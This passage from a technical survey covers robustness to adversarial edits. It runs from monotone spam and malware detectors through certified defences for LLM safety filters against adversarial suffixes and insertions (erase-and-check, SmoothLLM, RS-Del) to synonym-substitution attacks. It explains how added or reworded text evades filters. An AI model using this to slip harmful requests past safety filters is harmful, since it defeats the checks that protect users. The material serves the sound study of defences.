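The repaired filter can wrongly flag honest email. Suppose someone organising a staff award sends "meeting agenda claim prize". The old filter scored this message 1 and cleared it, but the repaired filter scores it 5 and flags it. Raising the threshold to 6 would clear the honest message, but it would also clear "claim prize".

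A spammer who inserts "meeting agenda" in front of "claim prize" produces exactly the honest message. Any filter that flags the spam and resists all additions therefore has to flag the honest message too, whatever its weights. The defender must accept the false alarm, let the spam through, or find a feature that separates the two messages and that a spammer can't fake, such as a verified sender at the recipient's own company.

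The repair also does nothing about word substitution. "Claim award" still scores 2.

### The cost in malware detection

Incer and colleagues compared a monotone detector with an ordinary one on 1.1 million Windows programs that the scanning service VirusTotal had checked between 2011 and 2014. They counted a program as malicious if at least four antivirus vendors did. They trained the detectors on 500,000 scans from before a given date, tested them on the next 40,000 scans, and repeated this for five dates. On average, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of the malware with a false-positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotone detector caught 61.9% with a false-positive rate of 1.0%.

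The authors describe this gap of about 13 percentage points as the loss accepted in exchange for security. It ranged from about 8 points at one date to about 20 at another. The gap reflects more than monotonicity, because the ordinary detector used all 200,000 features and the monotone one used only the 100,000 or so that the authors judged safe. Some of the loss must come from the discarded features, but the comparison doesn't show how much. The authors also ran no attacks, so the case for their detector's security depends on the reasoning in Proposition 1 and on their judgement of which features attackers can't easily lower.

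The effect of monotonicity on a classifier's performance varies with the data. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that monotone classifiers averaged 99% accuracy on a small collection of PDFs, with a false-positive rate under 2%. An ordinary neural network on the same task reached 99.9% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.07%. The difference in accuracy is small, but in an office that handles thousands of harmless PDFs a day, a false-positive rate near 2% would block many more of them than a rate of 0.07%.

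A defender can recover some of the lost detection by running a monotone detector alongside an ordinary one and flagging a program if either flags it. In one such combination, Incer and colleagues caught 73% of the malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The monotone detector caught 56%, and no permitted edit could get those programs through. The ordinary detector caught another 17%, which an attacker could still disguise.

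Microsoft, in an explanation of monotone models that credits this work, notes that attackers who want to evade one have to remove malicious features.

### Keeping the strongest evidence

Herzog and colleagues argue that much of the penalty comes from how detectors combine features. A typical Android detector keeps a fixed list of perhaps 10,000 strings, such as permissions and function names, and records which of them an app contains. The first layer of a neural network then adds up a set of learned numbers for each string present. Negative numbers from harmless strings can cancel positive ones from malicious strings, as "meeting" cancels part of "prize" in the toy filter.

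A developer could forbid negative weights throughout a network, but this limits what the network can learn. When the researchers did this to DeepDrebin, an existing detector, its F1 fell from 37.5 to 13.1. F1 is a score out of 100 that balances the share of malware caught against the share of alarms that are correct. Constraining only the last layer didn't help, because additions could still cancel evidence in earlier layers, and a white-box attack still evaded the detector every time.

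Their own detector, MalSets, processes each string separately. A general-purpose text encoder first turns the string into a list of 3,072 numbers, so even a string that never appeared in training gets a representation. A small trained network reduces this list to 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the largest value across all the app's strings (max-pooling). The final layer, or head, multiplies each of the 200 maxima by a weight that can't be negative and adds up the results.

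Write r(S) for the list of maxima of an app with the set of strings S, and o for the strings that an attacker adds. The proof of robustness is short. At every position,

r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S),

because adding values to a collection can't lower its maximum. The head never gives a lower score to a list with larger entries, so the app's score can't fall. The network that processes each string needs no monotonicity constraint, because an attacker who only adds strings leaves the existing ones as they were.

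Max-pooling alone doesn't protect the detector. If the head has negative weights, an attacker can lower the malware score by raising a maximum that has a negative weight. A white-box attack on a version with an ordinary head evaded 96.5% of correct detections.

The proof doesn't require max-pooling either. A version that summed the values instead also resisted every attack, because its string network never produced negative numbers and its head was monotone. Its F1 was 2.1 points lower, so max-pooling mainly improves detection.

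The researchers trained MalSets on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested it on 30 months of later apps, retraining it each month on 400 newly labelled examples. Attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code taken from harmless apps. None of the five attacks, which ranged from blind guessing to using full knowledge of the model, evaded MalSets. The proof implies this result, and the researchers computed the effect of each addition from stored feature lists, so the test mainly checks that the implementation matches the design.

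| Detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (weighted sum) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees, after Incer and colleagues | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |
| MalSets design, fixed list of strings | 42.9 | 35.0 | 18.4% |
| MalSets design, any string | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |

MalSets, the last row of the table, scores at least 14.5 points of F1 above the monotone versions of the three older detectors, mostly because it started from a higher score. Its relative loss is close to DREBIN's, and it lost more F1 points, 9.7 against 6.9. Monotone versions of the same design with a fixed list of strings come much closer. The one in the table trails MalSets by 3.4 points, and two versions with a longer list of 100,000 strings scored slightly above it, at 38.6 and 40.5. The authors say that MalSets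 has the smallest relative loss, but their own fixed-list version had a smaller one. Without an attacker, at least one existing detector also scored higher than MalSets, with an F1 of 43.6.

Under attack, the gap between the two versions depends on retraining. When attacked apps never entered the training data, the white-box attack cut the F1 of the ordinary-head version from 48.1 to 2.3, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. When the monthly retraining included attacked apps, the ordinary version recovered to 36.7. It reached only 30.3 when the attacker kept adding code until the app was unlikely to be chosen for labelling. Retraining can replace much of the protection that monotonicity provides, as Lowd and Meek's early results suggested, but it relies on analysts finding and labelling the right apps.

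A measurement on malware is relevant to the honest message about the staff award. For 32% of the malware, apparently, some harmless app had all the same features from the fixed list. A monotone detector can't flag such malware without also flagging the harmless app. When all strings were visible to the detector, the share fell to 3%. More detailed features help because fewer harmless apps then contain every feature of a malicious one.

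Herzog and colleagues exclude edits that delete strings (removal) or disguise them (obfuscation), although they accept that attackers can make both. They also exclude poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. Monotonicity implies that removing a string can never raise the score, but removal may lower it if the string supplies one of the 200 maxima, even if that string is common in harmless apps. Their claim that monotonicity protects MalSets when an attacker removes *benign* features therefore doesn't follow.

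### Merging interchangeable features

An attacker who replaces one function call with an equivalent removes one feature and adds another. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of CreateFile and CreateFileEx, which they treat as interchangeable ways for a program to create a file. Replacing one CreateFile call with CreateFileEx lowers the first count by 1 and raises the second by 1, so a monotone filter that uses the two counts separately may lose evidence. A filter that uses only their sum is unaffected because the sum doesn't change.

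Incer and colleagues had made similar changes by hand. Attackers can easily switch between loading a library when a program starts and loading it later, so they merged the two records into one. They also replaced the separate features for each packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) with a single feature for the use of any packer.

Gimenez and colleagues designed a system called ERDALT to find such combinations from examples of attacks. For each example, it computes the change in features, δ = φ(P′) − φ(P). The swap above gives −1 for CreateFile, +1 for CreateFileEx and 0 elsewhere. A first layer L, which can only form weighted sums of features, learns to make every entry of L(δ) at least zero. A monotone network then scores the output of L.

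By their Proposition 3, ERDALT is robust if the number of possible changes δ is finite and the system has learned from all of them. An attacker who makes several edits changes the features by δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ. Because L forms weighted sums, its output changes by L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ). No term has a negative entry, so no entry of the output can fall, and neither can the score.

In practice, training uses only a sample of attacks and penalises negative entries without strictly ruling them out. ERDALT is therefore described as empirically robust, not certified. With 1,033 attack examples, it resisted 96.0% of attacks on EMBER features and had an AUC of 93.0%. The ordinary neural network resisted 82.0% and had an AUC of 91.6%, while the first layer without a monotone network resisted 91.0% and had an AUC of 94.3%.

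A simpler method did better on both measures. The researchers discarded every feature that any example attack had lowered and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the rest. The forest resisted every attack and had an AUC of 95.2%. Merging features keeps information that discarding them would lose, but that information didn't improve the result in this experiment.

Merging can also help the spam filter. If it counts "prize" and "award" as one feature with weight +3, then "claim award" scores 5 and the substitution fails. But the filter can no longer treat the two words differently, even if "award" appears mostly in legitimate email.

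If an attacker can undo an edit, a monotone filter must give the message the same score before and after it, because the score cannot fall in either direction. An attacker who may add and delete words without limit can turn any message into any other, so the only filters that meet the definition of robustness against that attacker flag everything or nothing.

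## Adding text to a prompt

A language model used as a safety filter reads the whole text at once, so its developers can't make its score monotone by setting a few word weights to zero, as they could with the toy spam filter. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) protect such a filter against added text without changing the filter. They run it on the prompt and on many shortened versions, and flag the prompt if the filter flags any of them. This gives a certificate for a limited amount of added text, but it also produces false alarms when the added words make a harmful text harmless.

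### Three ways to add text

Kumar and colleagues measure text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Let P + α mean P followed by α, and let |α| be the number of tokens in α. An attacker who may add up to l tokens to a prompt P has one of three feasible sets:

- Suffix: {P + α : |α| ≤ l}
- Insertion: {P₁ + α + P₂ : P₁ + P₂ = P and |α| ≤ l}
- Infusion: {P₁ + τ₁ + P₂ + τ₂ + … + τₘ + Pₘ₊₁ : P₁ + … + Pₘ₊₁ = P and m ≤ l}

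In suffix mode, the attacker adds text after the prompt. In insertion mode, the attacker adds a single block of text anywhere, including before the prompt. In infusion mode, the attacker scatters single tokens throughout the prompt. If a spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda" to "claim prize", then "claim prize meeting agenda" uses a suffix, "claim meeting agenda prize" inserts one block, and "claim meeting prize agenda" needs infusion.

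A suffix adds text only at the end of the prompt, an insertion adds a single block anywhere in it, and infusion allows any additions within the budget. Each set of edits contains the one before it. The attacks Kumar and colleagues knew of used suffixes or single blocks. None needed infusion, which they included to prepare for attacks that might.

### Erase-and-check

Their procedure, erase-and-check, has a maximum erase length d. In suffix mode it works as follows:

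1. Run the filter on the input. If the filter flags it, flag the input and stop.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Then do the same with the last two tokens, the last three, and so on up to d.
3. Flag the input if the filter flags any of these versions. Otherwise clear it.

To prove this, suppose the filter flags P, and an attacker appends some α of at most d tokens. Erasing the last |α| tokens of P + α gives back P. The procedure checks this version and the filter flags it, so the procedure flags P + α. In insertion mode, the procedure tries erasing each block of up to d tokens, including the attacker's block. In infusion mode, it tries erasing each set of up to d tokens, including the exact set the attacker added.

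Although a language model may give different verdicts on the same text, the procedure flags P + α with at least the probability that the filter flags P, because one of its checks is of P itself. Averaging over a collection of harmful prompts gives the paper's Theorem 1: under any attack within the budget, erase-and-check flags at least as large a share of the prompts as the filter flags when they are unmodified. Researchers can therefore measure certified accuracy without running an attack.

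The proof treats the input as a sequence of tokens, but a provider receives characters and divides them into tokens itself. If a spammer changes "prize" to "prizes", the new word may be a single token, in which case erasing tokens cannot recover "prize". A provider could solve this problem by erasing characters instead, but it would have more versions to check.

### Counts and accuracies

The number of versions depends heavily on the mode. Take an input of 50 tokens, including anything the attacker added, and erase at most 20. In suffix mode there are 20 shortened versions. In insertion mode, a block of j tokens can start at 51 − j places, so the number of versions is

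50 + 49 + … + 31 = 810.

In infusion mode, the procedure has to try every choice of 1 to 20 tokens out of 50, which gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ versions. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 3,600 years.

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on harmful prompts from AdvBench. One was Llama 2, a general language model that they instructed to label requests as harmful or not. The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. Llama 2 flagged 92% of all 520 prompts, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 that the researchers had kept out of its training. By Theorem 1, these rates are also the certified accuracies in every mode and for every erase length.

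The erase length affects how many harmless prompts the procedure wrongly flags, because every extra version is another chance for the filter to make a mistake.

| Mode | Versions of a 50-token input, up to 20 erased | Harmless prompts cleared, DistilBERT | Harmless prompts cleared, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 20 | 98%, up to 20 erased | 97%, up to 20 erased |
| Insertion | 810 | 98.3%, up to 30 erased | Fell too far beyond 12 erased |
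| Infusion | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 99.2%, up to 6 erased | Tested only up to 3 erased |

With six scattered tokens, the DistilBERT version took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

DistilBERT dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023, so these accuracies are for old models. The proof applies to any filter, but a newer one would have its own accuracies. The tests were also easy in some respects, because the harmless prompts had only 8 to 33 tokens and averaged about 14. Erasing up to 20 tokens therefore usually meant checking every beginning of the prompt, and raising the limit to 30 added few versions. The results are little guide to how often the procedure would wrongly flag a message of several hundred tokens.

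### Which texts the procedure flags

Let B be the set of texts that the filter flags by itself. Erase-and-check flags exactly the texts that an attacker can make from a member of B by adding at most d tokens in the chosen mode. The proof above shows that it flags all of these texts. It flags no others, because it flags a text only if erasing at most d tokens can leave a member of B.

The procedure therefore flags any text made by adding to a text in B, as long as the additions stay within the budget. This is weaker than the upward closure of a monotone malware detector, because a flagged text outside B has already used part of the budget, and further additions can exceed it. Suppose a provider runs the original toy spam filter in suffix mode with d = 2. The procedure flags "claim prize meeting agenda", because erasing the last two words leaves "claim prize". If the spammer appends "meeting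 agenda" again, erasing two words leaves a message that scores 1, and the procedure clears the longer message.

Suffix mode with no limit on d is fully closed under append-only edits, because it checks every beginning of the text and in effect uses the highest score among them. Appending text adds new beginnings but keeps the old ones, so the highest score can't fall. For n tokens, this takes n checks, whereas infusion mode with no limit would take 2ⁿ − 1, excluding the empty text.

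MalSets, the malware detector described earlier, also relies on a maximum, but it scores each of an app's strings separately. Herzog and colleagues contrast it with earlier security detectors that score segments of text, where an attacker can lower a segment's score by appending words to it. The same problem would affect a prompt filter that scored each sentence separately and kept the highest score. An attacker could not lower that score by adding sentences, but could do so by adding words to the highest-scoring sentence. The filter would also miss a request that is harmful only when two sentences are read together.

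Another approach is to build monotonicity into the language model. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) restricts the weights in a model's feed-forward layers, which process each token's internal numbers. On a summarisation task, the restricted model was more robust to attack than the ordinary model and scored only slightly lower on a measure of overlap with reference summaries (24.2 against 25.0). The restriction would not by itself make a filter's score monotone in added text, because language models combine information from different tokens using attention weights that add up to 1. A new token can therefore take weight away from the old ones, much as added words dilute a histogram.

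### When added words remove the harm

Suppose a filter flags "Send me your password" as phishing. Someone then asks, "Send me your password is what a phishing mail says; how do I spot one?" A filter should allow this sensible question. But it adds only eleven words to the flagged text, so erase-and-check with d = 20 will probably erase them, check the four words that remain, and flag the question.

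As the theorem guarantees, the procedure flags P + α whenever the filter flags P. The theorem does not establish that P + α is harmful whenever P is. That is usually close to true for malware padded with code that never runs, but in a text, later words can show that earlier ones were a quotation, deny them, or ask a question about them.

As with the honest message about the staff award, a more accurate filter would not help, and the provider has to choose between keeping the certificate and giving the correct answer. A smaller budget helps in some cases, but in insertion mode one added word can be enough to force this choice, as when "Never" is added to "Send me your password".

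The certificate covers the question about spotting phishing even though it is useless to a phisher, just as a monotone spam filter has to flag "this offer is a joke". Excluding useless additions would require determining which ones keep the harm, and that is what the filter was supposed to do in the first place.

The reported accuracies on harmless prompts probably don't reflect this drawback. Kumar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for safe and useful prompts. Their published examples ask about subjects such as solar energy, Halloween and Marie Curie, and none quotes anything harmful. Prompts like those in XSTest, the test for over-cautious systems, would be harder to classify correctly.

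The researchers did reduce another kind of false alarm by training DistilBERT to treat shortened versions of harmless prompts as harmless. This probably explains why it handled long erase lengths better than Llama 2 did. But if the password question were among the training prompts, the filter would learn to treat "Send me your password" as harmless, and the certificate for that text would be lost.

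Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, also observe that 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a safe one, for example with a suffix that asks the model to refuse and explain the danger. Some randomised detectors had remained more than 60% robust against attacks with 20-token suffixes, but Chen and colleagues argue that the true figure must be much lower because suitable suffixes clearly exist. Their argument holds if robustness means that the detector's verdict doesn't change. But if the suffix has made the request safe, the detector is correct to clear it, so these suffixes are not evidence that an attacker can get a harmful answer.

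### Assuming that the added text is fragile

Erase-and-check is slow, so Kumar and colleagues tried faster variants that lack a certificate. One checks a random 30% of the shortened versions in suffix mode. It flagged more than 90% of harmful prompts with attack suffixes of up to 20 tokens, although a 30% sample includes the exact original prompt only about 30% of the time. Most of the detections must therefore have come from versions that still contained part of the suffix or had lost part of the prompt. The suffixes apparently stopped working when incomplete. However, the researchers had optimised them against the filter alone, not the whole procedure, so the optimisation had not favoured suffixes that still work when incomplete.

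*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that relies on attack suffixes failing when some of their characters are changed. The defence makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each, anywhere in the prompt. The language model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are objectionable. The defence then returns an answer that matches the majority verdict. In tests on Vicuna and Llama 2, randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could bring an attack's success rate below 1%.

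To calculate how often the defence works, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters have changed and succeeds otherwise. Suppose SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy of a 240-character prompt, and the last 100 characters are the suffix. If k = 6, about 98% of copies have at least six changes in the suffix, so the attack fails on them. With ten copies, the attack is then extremely unlikely to succeed on a majority.

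Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on 7-billion-parameter versions of the same two models and found that it rarely holds. The success rate declined gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero at any k. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013,

where i is the number of changed characters. The curve gives 4.4% at six characters and never goes below 1.3%.

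They replace the assumption with a weaker one, in which an attack may still succeed on a share ε of the copies with at least k changes. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, the attack in the example fails on at least 93% of copies, so a majority vote among ten still almost always protects the model. This is more realistic, but k and ε come from measurements of particular attacks. A new attack could produce text that still works after more changes. Ordinary language often does, for example when "Send me your pasword" is still understood as a request for a password.

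Erase-and-check limits how much text the attacker can add and, in suffix mode, where it can go, but it allows any content. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the added suffix is fragile, meaning that it stops working when a few of its characters are changed. The guarantee gives the probability of stopping such a suffix, but neither the provider nor the interface can enforce fragility, so an attacker is free to look for a suffix that isn't fragile.

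### Certificates based on edit distance

Other certificates limit the number of edits but not their content. Some, such as the one in *CluCERT* (2025), count only substitutions. *CluCERT* uses Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of the same length differ, so its certificate does not cover added or deleted words. Certificates based on edit distance cover insertions, deletions and substitutions, because edit distance is the smallest number of these edits that turns one sequence into another.

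Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, obtain such a certificate by random deletion. Their method makes many copies of an input, deletes each element of each copy with probability p, runs a classifier on what remains of each copy, and takes a vote. The certificate covers insertions and substitutions as well as deletions, although the method itself only deletes.

The case of added text shows why. Let μ be the share of shortened copies that the classifier flags before the attack. If an attacker adds r elements, the random deletions remove all of them with probability pʳ, and what remains then looks just like a shortened copy of the original. The classifier therefore flags at least a share pʳμ of the new copies, and the verdict holds as long as

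pʳμ > ½.

For any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions, the share μ falls by at most 1 − pʳ, so the verdict holds if μ − (1 − pʳ) > ½. The method estimates μ from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

Even if the classifier flags every copy, so that μ = 1, the number of edits can't exceed log ½ / log p. For p = 0.995 the maximum is 138. On one collection of Windows programs, the median certificate at that deletion rate covered 137 single-byte edits, one fewer than the maximum. The classifier correctly labeled 96.5% of the unmodified programs, compared with 98.9% without random deletion. It remained accurate after losing 99.5% of the bytes because the programs were very large, but 137 bytes was only about 0.06% of a typical file.

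A short prompt can lose far fewer tokens and still be judged reliably. To cover 20 added tokens, p must be at least 0.966, which leaves on average fewer than two tokens of a 50-token prompt. No filter could judge a request reliably from two tokens. Erase-and-check can cover 20 added tokens because it flags a prompt if *any* version looks harmful, whereas a vote requires a majority. Kumar and colleagues show that if their suffix procedure used a majority vote, it could certify at most half as many added tokens as it erases. They don't need a majority because they guarantee only that a flagged text stays flagged, while an edit-distance certificate can also cover verdicts that a text is harmless.

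Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still make sense. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length, so that roughly the same number of tokens remains in any sufficiently long text. In tests on a spam collection, two sets of reviews and a set of news articles, its certificates covered on average over 50% more edits than those of earlier methods, and accuracy on unmodified texts fell by at most two percentage points.

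These certificates also cover edits that change a text's meaning. The RS-Del paper gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier that keeps its verdict under every one-word change must be wrong about at least one of these sentences. The AdaptDel paper acknowledges that edit distance is only "a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

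Chen and colleagues certified how many token substitutions language-model detectors could withstand on AdvBench prompts. A detector built on GPT-4o withstood an average of 2.02 substitutions anywhere in the prompt. One built on Llama 3 withstood an average of 6.41 when the attacker could change tokens only in a reserved region at the end. Restricting where the attacker can change tokens should raise the certified number, but the detectors also differed, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the restriction.

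### Where the attacker may write

The message format, or template, usually puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) first. Documents, earlier messages and the user's latest message may follow, and the model then writes its reply. In Robey and colleagues' introductory example of a suffix attack, the system prompt stays fixed and the attacker adds text only at the end of the user's message.

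An attacker's suffix is at the end of the user's message but in the middle of the full input, because the template adds text after it. If a filter reads the full input, suffix-mode erasing starts in the wrong place, and the provider needs insertion mode. The provider can avoid needing insertion mode by erasing only within the user's message. For a 50-token message, that reduces the number of shortened versions from 810 to 20.

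Where an attacker can add text also matters for defences that remove it. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) describes a system that looks for an attack suffix and removes it or warns about it before the prompt reaches the language model. This defence is suited to cases where the attacker can write only at the end of the prompt, but an attacker who writes the whole message can put the added text at the front.

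Which parts are out of reach depends on the product:

- Someone who sends a document to another person's assistant may control only that document.
- A user of a chat website normally controls only their own messages.
- A developer who builds on a provider's model usually writes the system prompt as well, and some services also let the developer supply the first words of the reply.
- Someone who runs a model on their own computer controls every part, including the template, and can leave out the filter altogether.

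A study that holds the system prompt, the template and the start of the reply fixed covers attackers who use a chat interface but not those who run their own copy of the model. Asking the model to begin its reply in a certain way is an edit to the user's message, but writing those first words for it is an edit to the reply. A filter that checks only the user's message would miss the edit to the reply.

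If a provider stores a conversation and does not let the user change earlier messages, the user can only append text. Over many messages, the added text will exceed any fixed erase length. The provider could remove the limit and check every prefix of the conversation, so that no later message could undo a flag. But if a user pasted in a suspicious email and asked in the next message whether it was genuine, the flag on the email would block the rest of the conversation.

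## Rewording a text while keeping its meaning

The guarantees for added text rely on the original words remaining in the message. A spammer who changes "claim prize" to "claim award" removes one of them, and erasing words can't bring it back. Studies of rewording usually limit the attacker to meaning-preserving edits, as judged by some stated test. This limit is sensible because a filter ought to treat two texts with the same meaning alike. But many of the tests also accept edits that change the meaning, which inflates the attacks' success rates.

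### From rising scores to equal verdicts

A paraphrase usually lowers the counts of some words and raises those of others, so it can reduce even a monotone filter's score. The repaired spam filter therefore still lets "claim award" through, with a score of 2.

An attacker who can only add text can't get back to the original, but one who rewords it can, because if x′ means the same as x, then x means the same as x′. If a filter is robust at every text it flags, it must flag x′ whenever it flags x. It must also clear x′ whenever it clears x, because otherwise an attacker could evade the filter by rewording x′ as x. The filter's verdict must therefore be invariant, meaning constant, across all the texts that a chain of such edits can reach from x.

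In principle, a filter can be invariant to rewording without losing accuracy, because two texts with the same meaning usually deserve the same verdict. A filter that resists all additions, by contrast, has to flag some legitimate messages. Invariance reduces accuracy when the filter's test for sameness is too crude. Giving "award" the same weight as "prize", much as ERDALT's merged features would, brings the score of "claim award" back to 5, but it also raises "The court may award costs on your claim" from 2 to 5. The change also covers only one word, so "Collect your winnings" still scores 0.

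Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, write the requirement as a formula for filters that check a language model's responses. Let G(a) be the filter's estimate of the probability that response a is safe, with 0.5 as the dividing line between the labels "safe" and "unsafe". For an original response a₀ and a set A of its paraphrases, they require

label(G(a)) = label(G(a₀)) for every a in A.

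A low rate of label flips between paraphrases is a good sign only if the filter remains accurate, because a filter that labels everything safe never flips. When the researchers trained filters to give every paraphrase in a set the set's average score, the labels rarely flipped afterwards, but the scores moved towards "safe" and accuracy on separately labelled responses fell slightly. A more cautious target, which discounted a few unusually high or low scores, also reduced flips and raised accuracy for five of the six filters.

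### Four constraints on altered text

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) adapts the action spaces of Gilmer and colleagues to text. It defines a successful attack as one that fools the classifier and satisfies whichever of four constraints apply in a given setting. It illustrates the constraints with changes to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

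| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it | Automatic test | Human test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" | Synonym lists, similarity of embeddings | Readers rate whether the changes preserve the meaning |
| Grammaticality | The changes add no errors | "Shall I compares thee" | Grammar checker | Readers say whether the changes added errors |
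| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | Heavy misspelling | Edit distance | None needed |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unmodified | "Am I gonna compare thee" | A classifier trained to spot altered text | Readers guess which texts a computer altered |

A text can satisfy some of these constraints and break others. The line about a winter's day is grammatical and close to the original, but it has a different meaning. Not every attacker needs to satisfy all four. Readers of an illegally shared PDF, like viewers of the illegal boxing stream, will accept visible alterations.

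Rewording a text without changing its meaning usually leaves its correct label unchanged, but Morris and colleagues point out exceptions. For example, if a classifier has to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

### What the automatic tests let through

Edit distance is easy to compute but, as "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" showed, a poor guide to meaning. Replacing a word with a listed synonym can also change the meaning, because many words have several senses. In a film review that says "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, so "commend" is an acceptable replacement. But WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, also lists "urge", for the sense in which a travel agent recommends staying at home. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really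 Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, analysed 26,600 replacements that one WordNet-based attack had made in news stories. They found that 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. Most of the rest only changed the form of the word, which usually made the sentence ungrammatical. These shares are approximate, because the researchers used software to decide which sense each word had and did not ask readers whether they would accept the replacements.

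Other attacks choose replacements whose embeddings have a high cosine similarity to the original word's. This is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some attacks use an embedding adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Even in this adjusted embedding, Chiang and Lee found that a word's 30 nearest neighbours included on average only 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. About 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word.

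An attack then discards candidates whose similarity falls below a threshold. Chiang and Lee tested how well such a threshold separates synonyms in the right sense from other replacements. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, it scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense.

Many attacks also compare embeddings of the whole sentence, or of the words around the change. This test was worse at detecting antonyms, which lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even when the researchers replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, while attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Two sentences that share most of their words get similar embeddings, even when the other words change the meaning.

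### When people set the thresholds

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with near neighbours until a classifier makes a mistake. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts and asked ten people per text whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They avoided asking whether the two texts were similar, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words.

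They proposed an average rating of 4, or "agree", as the minimum for an acceptable attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. On average, only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer for a text.

Next, the researchers used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for word pairs and 0.98 for sentence pairs, and rejected any change in which a grammar checker found a new error. They then reran TextFooler's search under these limits against a classifier built on the language model BERT.

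| Texts | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, stricter limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews of services | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
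| MNLI sentence pairs | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset, mostly because of the threshold for words. When the researchers removed only that threshold, the rate rose to between 52.9% and 87.1%. Removing only the threshold for sentences raised it to between 22.9% and 45.0%, and removing the grammar check added less than two points.

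TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because its limits allowed more edits, not because its search method was better. Under identical limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the looser limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the stricter ones.

Morris and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. This conclusion is fair, but it doesn't extend to rewording in general, because the search replaced only single words and could not restructure a sentence. The strict thresholds probably also excluded many good replacements, since Chiang and Lee found that synonyms with the right sense are often no closer to the original word than those with the wrong sense.

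The grammar check also missed many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported only 0.97 errors. They noticed that the stricter attack often relied on such wrong verb forms. An attack that searches for any edit that passes its tests tends to find the mistakes those tests miss.

### A survey of 378 readers

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) carried out a much larger survey. They ran nine word-replacement attacks with default settings against classifiers that label film and service reviews as positive or negative. They then showed the results to 378 adults, using more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words.

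Each participant first read five altered texts and five unrelated originals, mixed together. They labelled each one positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They later saw four more altered texts, first alone and then beside the originals.

Participants chose the original label for 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The authors conclude that people would classify 28.14% of altered texts differently from the originals. But participants also disagreed with the labels of 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the difference of about 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the attacks' effect on how people classify the texts.

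For texts altered by two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, participants chose the original label only 55.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. For four other attacks, including TextFooler at 85.9%, the rate was not statistically significantly different from the rate for unaltered texts.

An edit can keep a text's label more easily than its meaning, because a review can stay positive while praising something else. Participants compared altered texts with their originals and rated how well the edits preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rating was 2.11, and the best attack scored only 2.67.

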